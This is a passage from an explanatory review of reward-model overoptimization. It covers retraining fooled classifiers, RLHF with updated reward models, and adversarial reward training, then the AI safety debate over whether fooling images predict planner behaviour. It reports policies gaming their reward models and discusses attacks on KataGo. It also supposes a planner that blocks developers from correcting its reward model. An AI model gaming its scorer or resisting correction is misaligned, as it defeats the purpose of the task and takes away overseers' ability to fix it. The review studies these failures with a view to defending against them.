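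## What retraining the scorer changes

Developers can collect the outputs that exploited a frozen scorer, label them as bad and retrain the scorer on them. How much this helps depends on what exploits the next search finds in the retrained scorer.

### Fooling images as an extra category

Nguyen and colleagues tried this remedy on the two classifiers they had fooled. They put images from the CPPN search into an extra category and trained a new network on the enlarged collection. Then they evolved images against the new network. The extra category gives softmax the "none of these" answer that it otherwise lacks. With $n$ ordinary categories and a logit $f_{n+1}$ for the extra one, the confidence in category $c$ becomes

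$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c}}{e^{f_{n+1}} + \sum_{j \le n} e^{f_j}}$$

An image can now reach 90% for "lion" only if its lion logit exceeds its logit for the extra "fooling" category by at least 2.2. The defence works if the network gives new fooling images a high logit for that category.

Retraining on fooling images mostly failed on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues trained a series of 15 networks, adding 6,000 fooling images at the first retraining and 1,000 at each later one. The median confidence in newly evolved images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it was above 97% for the other thirteen. The gains didn't accumulate, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of the training images by the end.

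On ImageNet, a single retraining lowered the network's median confidence in fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%, and the network remained as accurate on ordinary photographs. This took 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary category had. With a fooling category of ordinary size, retraining didn't prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet because CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits.

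The retrained network put 45 of 70 recognizable CPPN images from PicBreeder in the fooling category, although it had never seen CPPN images like these. It had evidently learned, at least in part, to detect the style of CPPN images, whether or not they showed an object. That helps against another CPPN search, but it may not help against fooling images that look like static.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the defence on three classifiers, using a similar number of fooling images (10,000) for training. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

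| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original length | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct, extended | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining produced a large improvement only for ResNet-50 against direct encoding, and the search still fooled that network in 35.4% of the categories. The SPOOF figures from before and after retraining aren't directly comparable, because the search had 50,000 tries per category before and 150,000 after. Gupta and colleagues found that retraining delayed SPOOF, so it may help somewhat where a defender can limit the number of tries.

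AlexNet's median confidence in CPPN images fell by only 7 percentage points here, compared with 76 in the earlier experiment. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, while Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole network. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the other layers still turned each image into the same internal features as before. If a fooling image and a photograph have similar features, a new last layer can't separate them. The results show that retraining only the last layer achieves little, but they don't show how well a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer would resist fooling images if developers retrained all of it.

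### A discriminator that keeps learning

GANs avoid a frozen scorer from the start. If the discriminator were frozen and gave each image $x$ a probability $D(x)$ of being real, the objective of the generator $G$ would be

$$\max_G\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log D(G(z))\big]$$

Against a fixed discriminator, the best generator ignores the random numbers $z$ and always draws the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, because its average score can't exceed the score of that image. Metz and colleagues made this point in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016). Likewise, a policy trained on reward alone, without a KL penalty, does best by giving each prompt its single highest-scoring output. The generators trained on the aesthetic score moved toward this optimum when they produced near-identical pictures.

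In ordinary GAN training, the two networks take turns training. If the generator draws the same dog over and over, the discriminator sees that dog many times among the generated images and hardly ever among the real ones. It learns to give the dog a low score, and the generator has to draw something else. This counteracts the collapse but doesn't guarantee variety, because the generator can switch to another overrated image, and the discriminator may then only learn to lower that image's score.

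The discriminator always has correct labels to learn from, because the developer knows which images came from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues also labelled their fooling images by source. Such labels take no extra work to produce, but they don't measure quality. A well-drawn dog from the generator still counts as fake, and most of the recognizable PicBreeder images ended up in the fooling category. A reward model has to score the quality of an output, so labelling outputs by source isn't enough to retrain it.

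### Fresh comparisons from people

Reward models usually get their labels from people, who can keep judging outputs while the policy trains. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents this way to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's recent behaviour and chose the better one. The reward model kept training on the growing set of comparisons, and the policy trained on its latest scores. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

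Christiano and colleagues also tried an offline version, in which they collected all the comparisons at the beginning. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. Its rallies could be extremely long, repeating the same sequence of moves.

The offline reward model had captured only part of the goal, probably because an untrained agent misses most balls and the early clips therefore show many lost points and few won ones. The resulting play would look competent in a short clip, and in that respect it is more like a padded summary than a fooling image that looks like static. If people had kept comparing clips, they could have corrected the reward model by preferring the ones in which the agent scored.

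Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a similar method on nine Atari games, but first trained the policy on demonstrations by human players. The fullest version used 500 comparisons at the start and 6,300 during training. In most of the experiments, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip earned more points. The game's score, which the agent never saw, also served as a measure of true performance.

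Ibarz and colleagues then froze finished reward models and trained new agents against them. The predicted reward rose while the true score fell. This is a harder test than the Pong experiment, because these reward models had received corrections throughout an earlier training run. But those corrections covered only situations that the earlier agent had reached. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations that no comparison covered. A reward model that worked well while it was being updated may therefore fail if a developer freezes it and trains a new agent against it.

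### Repeated rounds with language models

Developers of language models usually update the reward model in rounds, because continuous updates are inconvenient when people have to read long answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much four rounds help. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a new proxy reward model on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. The main experiments used proxies with 70 million parameters and a policy with 410 million.

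In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances if the policy had been reset to its original weights at the start of each round. Training each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained.

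Part of the improvement comes from having more data. The first proxy was trained on only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also kept the gold score positive. They had no more data than the first proxy, so training on comparisons that covered what a trained policy writes evidently helped.

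Correcting the reward model didn't always correct the policy. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of starting over, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. A policy that always writes nearly the same thing gives the new reward model few better answers to reinforce. They also tried starting each round from weights partway between the start and end of the previous round:

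$$\phi_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\phi_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\phi_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

This version improved on average from round to round, but it didn't rescue the runs that had overoptimized badly.

Ideally, the rounds would end at a stable reward model, one that wouldn't change if developers retrained it on the outputs of a policy optimized against it. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges quickly to such a model. The theorem assumes, among other things, that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs, which generally isn't true here. Raising one output's reward by 0.001 multiplies its odds under the best policy by $e^{0.001/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at the β of 0.0001 that Wolf and colleagues used. Even a slight correction to the reward model can therefore shift the best policy to very different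 outputs, which have errors of their own.

Fresh comparisons can correct an error that the policy already exploits, as long as a rater sees an example and prefers something else. If a share $q$ of the outputs contain the exploit, the chance that at least one of them appears among $m$ comparisons is

$$1 - (1-q)^{2m}$$

With 1,000 comparisons of two outputs each, an exploit in 1% of outputs will appear about 20 times. An exploit in one output out of 10,000 has an 18% chance of appearing at all. If this rarer exploit raises the reward, further training will probably make it more common, and a later round of retraining can then correct it. That may be too late if a single instance does serious harm.

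Raters also have to recognize the error. If they prefer an answer because they don't notice that its reasoning is fabricated, the new comparison trains the reward model to score such answers even higher. The experiments by Wolf and colleagues can't show this problem, because the same gold model supplies the labels and defines quality.

### Adversarial training without new human labels

Human comparisons are expensive, so some developers generate the corrections automatically. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a second policy whose only job was to find answers that a target reward model overrates. They needed some way to identify bad answers without asking people, and they used another reward model for this. With $R_1$ for the target and $R_2$ for the other model, both put on a common scale, the searching policy received

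$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the average score the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. Once an answer scores above average with the target, the policy gains mainly by lowering the answer's score from the other model, because $\lambda$ was about 10.

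The search worked on three leading reward models. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion-parameter model to answers without punctuation. People agreed that the higher-scoring answer was the worse one in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

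Ordinary training rarely led to such answers. When Bukharin and colleagues trained policies against the same reward models for three times the optimal duration, people found comparable errors in only 18% to 24% of cases. A normal language model can learn to write high-scoring gibberish without the remapped vocabulary that Zhang and colleagues used, but the one that did was explicitly rewarded for answers that the other reward model scored low.

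To correct a reward model, researchers added about 1,000 comparisons to its training data, each with an ordinary answer marked as better than an adversarial one. They trained a new reward model, searched for errors in it, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

The added labels are based on the assumption that an answer is bad if the two reward models strongly disagree about it. Bukharin and colleagues checked this assumption against a gold model. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality (−0.05). Among the adversarial answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Extreme disagreement is therefore a fairly good sign of a bad answer, but some labels are probably wrong. For two of the three large reward models, people judged that about a fifth of the attacks had failed.

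With a corrected reward model, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary one. Its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was to delay the decline. The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial comparisons made the results worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among them.

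This method can correct errors that only one of the two reward models makes, but like an ensemble, it misses answers that both overrate, such as answers with unnecessary lists. The search stopped succeeding after two rounds, but a different or longer search might still succeed, as the extended runs against image classifiers showed.

### Updating the reward model from its own scores

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new labels or a second reward model. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. R2M then forms a new comparison with the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

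Training on such comparisons alone can't reverse a mistake. If a padded answer has the highest score, the update widens its lead. R2M also adds a term that spreads out the scores within each group of answers, which amplifies correct and incorrect rankings alike.

R2M's second change gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes while processing each answer. Only this change can bring in new information. Huang, Xia and colleagues found that answers with similar hidden states tend to get similar human judgments. A small added module learns to use these numbers, while most of the reward model stays frozen.

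The updated reward models were more accurate on held-out comparisons, reaching 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, up from 72.3% for the original reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, which scores chat models by how often a judge prefers their answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 38.2% of comparisons with R2M and 30.2% with the frozen reward model. For summaries of Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6% with R2M.

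A simpler version retrained only the reward model's final layer on its own rankings, without the hidden states. The Llama policy's win rate rose slightly, to 31.8%, but the win rate for summaries fell to 66.9%, well below the result with a frozen reward model. Self-labelling may not be the only cause, since training the reward model beforehand on additional labelled comparisons lowered the summary result almost as much, to 67.3%. Most of R2M's advantage seems to depend on the hidden states. When the experimenters replaced them with random noise, the Llama policy did worse than with the frozen reward model.

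These results are weaker evidence that R2M prevents overoptimization. The policies earned higher rewards during training, but the reward model had changed, and one term of its loss spreads the scores apart. Its accuracy improved on ordinary comparisons, which can't show how it would score outputs unlike them. R2M's policies also moved further from the reference policy than those trained against a frozen reward model, so they were more likely to produce such outputs.

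## Whether fooling images are evidence about AI systems that optimize

In the experiments described so far, developers ran the search, which changed pixels, tokens or a policy's weights. A future AI system might search over plans itself. It would predict the results of many possible plans, score the predictions with a reward model and carry out the plan that scored highest. AI safety researchers disagree about whether fooling images are evidence of what such a system would find.

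### A planner with a flawed reward model

The argument that fooling images are evidence about AI systems that optimize starts from generous assumptions. People can judge outcomes perfectly, but judging every outcome would cost too much, so developers train a reward model on a sample of judgments. The AI system has no hidden goal and seeks whatever the reward model scores highly. It can also plan, so it can find sequences of actions it has never tried. The only flaw is that the reward model gives wrong scores to some situations unlike its training data.

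Such a system could exploit the flaw directly by getting access to the reward model's weights, using gradient ascent to find the situation with the highest score, and then working out how to bring that situation about. Researchers use the same kind of gradient ascent for feature visualization. When they run it on a classifier's score for "dog", the result may have a Dalmatian's spots, but it isn't a picture of a dog. If the highest-scoring situation resembled a good one only as closely as that image resembles a dog, it could be terrible to live in.

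Realistic pictures of dogs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a function picked at random from those that fit the training photographs would almost certainly reach its highest value on some other kind of image. This makes a strange maximum likely, but it doesn't establish how strange, because the network's architecture and the training procedure favour functions that generalize. The maximum might be a spotted pattern that still has some features of a dog, or it might be more like the static that a classifier labels "lion", in which most people see nothing of a lion.

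Making reward models more capable may not prevent such errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems (2023)*, an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent that researchers had trained specifically to beat it, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. An early version of the attack won 99% of games against KataGo without search, but failed once KataGo examined as few as 32 positions per move. A later version still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million.

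KataGo is a player, not a reward model, so the result shows only that great skill at a task doesn't guarantee robustness. The evidence from reward models is mixed. Larger reward models delayed overoptimization in experiments by Gao and colleagues, but a reward model that ranked first on a standard test scored gibberish higher than GPT-5's answers.

The FAR.AI essay puts a 20% probability on researchers solving the problem before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It puts 45% on them solving it afterwards and 35% on them never solving it. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These are subjective estimates from 2023. The essay also cites cryptography as a hopeful precedent. Codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades, but a standard that governments and companies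 adopted in 2001 has withstood their efforts.

### Samples from a generator and the maximum of a scorer

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) draws a more hopeful lesson from images. It answers Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. If a description of them left out boredom, for example, the best future by that description might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet a website that displays computer-generated faces almost never shows one without a nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but a network trained on many photographs makes smaller errors. Grace suggests that an AI system that learned human values this well might carry them out better than a person does.

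Critics answered that these faces are the wrong test, because the website shows samples from a generator, while an optimizer would look for the image that a face scorer rates highest. They expected that image to be grotesque, and wanted to see it before they found the comparison reassuring.

Part of the disagreement came from two meanings of "the most face-like image". It can mean the most typical face, which looks like an ordinary person. A GAN produces this face when its latent variables are all zero, the centre of their usual distribution. The phrase can also mean the image that a classifier or discriminator scores highest. The critics held that only the second meaning matters for an AI system with a goal. Someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most probable one, which may be a single word. They need a scorer that can recognize excellence, even among essays that a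 search has selected for high scores.

The two sides also measured errors differently. Let $U(x)$ be the value that people would give a situation $x$ and $V(x)$ the value that a trained network gives it. One measure averages the difference over ordinary situations:

$$d_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,|U(x) - V(x)|$$

Another is the amount people lose when a system brings about the situation $x_V$ that maximizes $V$, instead of the situation $x_U$ that maximizes $U$:

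$$d_{\text{max}} = U(x_U) - U(x_V)$$

An error of 50 points on one situation in a billion adds only 0.00000005 points to the average error, but it can determine which situation scores highest. Grace argues that more training data makes the learned values more accurate. This is most plausible for the average error, but the critics were worried about errors in the highest-scoring situation.

That second measure may be too strict, however. One critic expected it to be very large even between two people with similar values. Grace points out that human values already vary, so leaving the future to an AI system whose values fell within the human range would be no worse than leaving it to other people. The critics could answer that no person can search all possible futures for the one that maximizes their values.

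Defenders of the comparison added that it was never about whether scorers can withstand a search. It was about whether machine learning leaves out important parts of a complicated concept, and many people had expected it to. They also objected that modern image generators don't work by maximizing a score. A diffusion model can combine a model of realistic images, $p(x)$, with a classifier that steers it towards a category $c$. It then samples roughly from

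$$p_w(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^w$$

where $w$ sets how strongly the classifier steers. At $w = 1$, this gives realistic images of the category. As $w$ rises, the classifier's score counts for more, so sampling and maximizing are two ends of one scale. The formula has the same form as the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, with $w$ in place of $1/\beta$.

The scorer's range affects how large $w$ can get before freakish images become a problem. Suppose a freakish image is $e^{-100}$ times as probable as an ordinary face. If a classifier gives the ordinary face 99% and the freakish one almost 100%, $w$ has to reach about 10,000 before the two are equally likely. If a reward model overrates the freakish image by 20 points, a $w$ of 5 is enough. The success of image generators is therefore less reassuring about reward models.

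The searches by Nguyen, Gupta and their colleagues partly meet the critics' request by showing that high-scoring images for ordinary object classifiers can look like abstract patterns, TV static or a nearly empty canvas. But these searches didn't use a face discriminator, and the critics predicted the result for one without running the search. Santurkar and colleagues got recognizable pictures from an adversarially trained classifier, but their search could move only a limited distance from its starting point, so it didn't show the unrestricted maximum either.

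In other experiments relevant to the missing nose, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to detect more than half of the parts that an editor had removed from photographs, and a scorer trained on human preferences could barely distinguish undistorted pictures from distorted ones. Current networks can therefore draw an object with all its parts more reliably than some scorers can detect a missing part. The generators and scorers in these tests were different networks, but a planner would likewise depend on its scorer to detect what a plan leaves out.

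### Typical plans and unusual good ones

If image generators avoid grotesque faces by staying close to real photographs, a planner might similarly stay close to realistic plans. It would learn a distribution of plans and use a scorer to steer towards those with good results. An unrealistic plan, like a distorted face, would be a failure of realism, and it would usually just fail when the system tried it. The dangerous mistake would be a realistic plan with terrible results, like a lifelike picture of a corpse when the request was for a happy person. To prevent that, the scorer would only need to be accurate on realistic plans, which is much easier than being accurate on everything a search could reach.

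Supporters of this approach are encouraged that networks could recognize objects in photographs very accurately years before other networks could generate realistic images. Judging plans may likewise be easier than making them. But Nesmachnow and Toutouh searched for errors among the images a generator can produce and found many confident mistakes, although some may have been the generator's fault.

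The main objection is that staying typical gives up some of the best plans. Quantilization, a proposal for limiting a search, makes the cost easy to calculate. The system takes a distribution of ordinary plans, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No plan can become more than $1/q$ times as probable as it was at the start:

$$P_q(\text{plan}) \;\le\; \frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{plan})}{q}$$

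When $q$ is one in a thousand, a disastrous plan that started with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most one in a thousand, however much the scorer overrates it. A brilliant plan with the same starting probability faces the same limit, so the restriction can't protect people from the scorer's errors without also limiting how much the system gains from the scorer's correct judgments.

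*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a similar trade-off between training methods. It rates the risk that a policy exploits its reward model as high. It rates the risk from imitating human demonstrations as low to medium, because imitation training doesn't reward a policy for fooling a scorer. But imitation limits the policy to roughly human performance.

Typical plans can be dangerous too. People start projects to build more powerful AI systems, so a model of human plans would give such a project a fair probability. A limit on unusual plans therefore wouldn't stop an optimizer from choosing that project if it scored well. A milder version occurs in language models, where a KL penalty does little to stop a policy from overusing lists that were already common in its answers.

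Supporters reply that a planner doesn't have to keep copying people. It can learn from its own simulated plans and so widen the range of what counts as typical. This would weaken the protection, though. Suppose that each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference policy, with the same reward model and the same β. After $k$ ideal rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,k\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

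Ten rounds with a β of 1 therefore have the same effect as one round with a β of 0.1. Each round looks cautious, but the reward model's errors build up unless developers correct them between rounds.

Another option is to penalize only what looks strange. Detecting unfamiliar situations is easier than judging how good they are, which a reward model has to do. The detector that Geirhos and colleagues trained to spot feature visualizations was very accurate, but nobody had searched for visualizations that would fool it. Strange things can also be harmless. The "fooling" category that Nguyen and colleagues added to a classifier included many pictures that people could recognize. A planner with such a detector might reject a new medicine or a new way of organizing a city just because it was unfamiliar.

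The critics proposed testing this trade-off by training a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces, then using a classifier to steer it towards faces. They predicted that good faces would be difficult or impossible to get. None of the image-generator experiments tried this. The closest evidence is that Stable Diffusion learned through reward training to draw a dolphin riding a bike, which it had never managed before. This shows that a system can go beyond its earlier successes without producing static. But the picture combined things that were already familiar to the generator, whereas a face would have been entirely new.

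Keeping outputs typical sometimes sacrifices little. In Flow-GRPO, for example, the KL penalty preserved picture quality without lowering the composition score. But that reward measured only one aspect of a picture. Staying near the reference policy may sacrifice much more when the scorer has to identify a plan better than anything people have tried.

### Correcting the scorer in time

GANs produce good faces because the discriminator keeps learning while the generator trains. Defenders of Grace's comparison therefore called the frozen discriminator a straw man, because no sensible developer would freeze it and search for the image it rates highest. Developers could likewise retrain a planner's scorer as the planner improves. They could also test plans in simulation first, so that the system would evaluate many plans for each one it carried out.

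The critics replied that people avoid freezing the discriminator because they know it would fail, and that this was the point of the example. It shows what happens when a powerful search optimizes against a scorer that isn't accurate outside its training data. The same situation arises whenever developers stop collecting labels and leave the system running. Reward models also usually stay fixed within a round of training, so the example is fairly close to current practice.

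Updating the reward model helped in the experiments with Atari agents and language models, which supports the view that results from a permanently frozen scorer overstate the danger for training of this kind.

Developers may not get the same opportunity with a planner. A policy that learns by trial and error has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, which gives raters a chance to see it. A system that predicts the results of its actions could work out an exploit without trying it first. If the first use causes irreversible harm, correcting the reward model afterward is too late. The system might also predict that developers will correct the reward model after seeing the result. The current reward model would score a future with that correction lower, so a plan that prevents the correction would score higher.

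None of the updating experiments tests this possibility. Their policies played Atari games, controlled simulated robots or wrote text for evaluation, and could not stop the next round of retraining. The experiments' success is evidence about correcting mistakes that people can survive and observe.

Mistakes in planning can also do more harm than mistakes in drawing faces. If a website's face generator draws a grotesque face once in a million attempts, it does little harm, and the developer can add the bad face to the training data. If a planning mistake could kill many people, the same error rate would be unacceptable, however good the average result.

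People can also spot a grotesque face at a glance, but they can't judge the results of a complicated plan so easily. If a thief steals a diamond and replaces the camera feed with video of it safely in its room, a rater who sees only the video will reward the wrong outcome. Simulated tests help only if people, or a scorer they trust, can recognize a bad result in the simulation. One participant in the dispute who found Grace's comparison persuasive accepted that faces and plans differ importantly in how easily people can judge them.

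*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues that a reward model that keeps learning can recover from an exploit if the people giving feedback notice the problem in time, but that the policy may find new exploits faster than people can respond. In the Go experiments, an opponent that began with random weights was winning decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received, or 6% against a version with an added defence. Finding a weakness can therefore take relatively little training. But KataGo's weights stayed fixed during the attack, so the experiments didn't test whether an attacker can find weaknesses faster than a defender that keeps learning can fix them.

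The outcome of such a race would depend on how many errors each correction removes. A few people could keep up with a fast policy if one comparison taught the reward model to reject a whole family of exploits, but human feedback would fall behind if each correction only moved the policy on to a similar exploit. In the adversarial training by Bukharin and colleagues, two rounds of corrections were enough to stop their search, which gives some grounds for optimism. However, digit classifiers were repeatedly fooled even after retraining, which is a reason for doubt.

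### Agents that don't aim at the score

Some researchers accept that every scorer has such errors but deny that an agent has to look for them. Two chemistry students illustrate this view, one who wants high marks from a particular teacher and one who wants to understand chemistry. At first they behave alike. As the first student gets better at predicting the teacher, he may find that flattery and confident handwriting also raise his marks. The second student has no reason to look for these tricks, because they wouldn't teach her any chemistry.

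On this view, the mistake is to build an agent like the first student, in which an actor proposes plans, a grader evaluates them, and the actor aims only for a high grade. The actor then works to fool the grader, and people have to hope that the grader isn't fooled. Making both more capable doesn't guarantee this, since a smarter actor also understands the grader better. Judging an honest plan may be easier than making one, but that advantage can disappear when the actor designs its plans to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

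A grader for making diamonds or planting flowers would also have exploitable errors, so the difficulty doesn't come from the complexity of human values. The ROUGE experiments support this, since overoptimization began even sooner with that simple formula than with a learned reward model. This weakens Grace's reassurance from faces, because a network can learn a complicated concept well and still give its highest score to something that isn't an example of it.

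The amount of search also matters. Suppose an agent compares equally good plans, and its estimates of their value have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. On average, the plan that looks best is overrated by 0.85σ if there are three plans and by 4.9σ if there are a million. This effect is known as the optimizer's curse, and it poses little risk to a person comparing three projects for next month. Real scorers can also make errors far larger than a normal distribution would suggest, and an agent that deliberately looks for these errors doesn't have to come across them by chance.

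The proposed alternative is an agent whose values guide its search instead of serving as the target. A person's liking for sweets influences which options come to mind and which ones the person takes, but it doesn't make them look for the experience that would most strongly activate the relevant brain cells. Small differences in the liking rarely matter. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own reasoning would predict that searching for plans that only seem to produce diamonds would leave it with fewer of them, so it would avoid that search even if its sense of what counts as a diamond had many errors.

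Grace makes a compatible argument about goals in general. A system could tidy a house through a huge collection of reflexes, each linking a situation to a movement, without searching for new ways to make the house tidier. Grace expects buyers to prefer systems that stop well short of maximizing if maximizers cause too many harmful side effects. Fooling images would then be weak evidence about the systems people use, because those systems wouldn't run the kind of search that finds such images.

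One answer is that people want a scorer so they can find better plans than they would think of themselves. An agent that considers only a few familiar plans avoids most of the optimizer's curse but gives up much of the benefit of a powerful search. An agent that considers many plans must use its own predictions to tell which parts of the search are likely to mislead it. Those predictions can also be wrong, but the agent has no incentive to make them wrong.

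A more practical difficulty is how developers would give an agent the right values. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* points out that training an agent on a reward model favours whatever scores well, even if the agent never tries to exploit anything. For example, training taught the small model to answer every mathematics problem with a useless promise to solve it step by step, without the model needing to want a high score or know that a scorer existed.

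The case against building agents that aim at a grade concerns what an agent does after training, so this example doesn't refute it. The experiments on overoptimization can't settle the question, because they measure what policies produce, not what they would seek if they could plan. Pixel search and best-of-n selection do explicitly optimize a score, but the developer designed them to. A useful test would train agents that plan, give them a chance to exploit a known error in their scorer, and check whether they exploit it when doing so plainly defeats the purpose of the task.

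Even if an agent has good values and is reluctant to fool itself, others could still fool it. The FAR.AI essay treats this as less worrying than a flawed reward model, since the agent might be able to find and repair its own weaknesses. If it can't, a hostile government or another AI system could search for inputs that make the agent act against its own aims.
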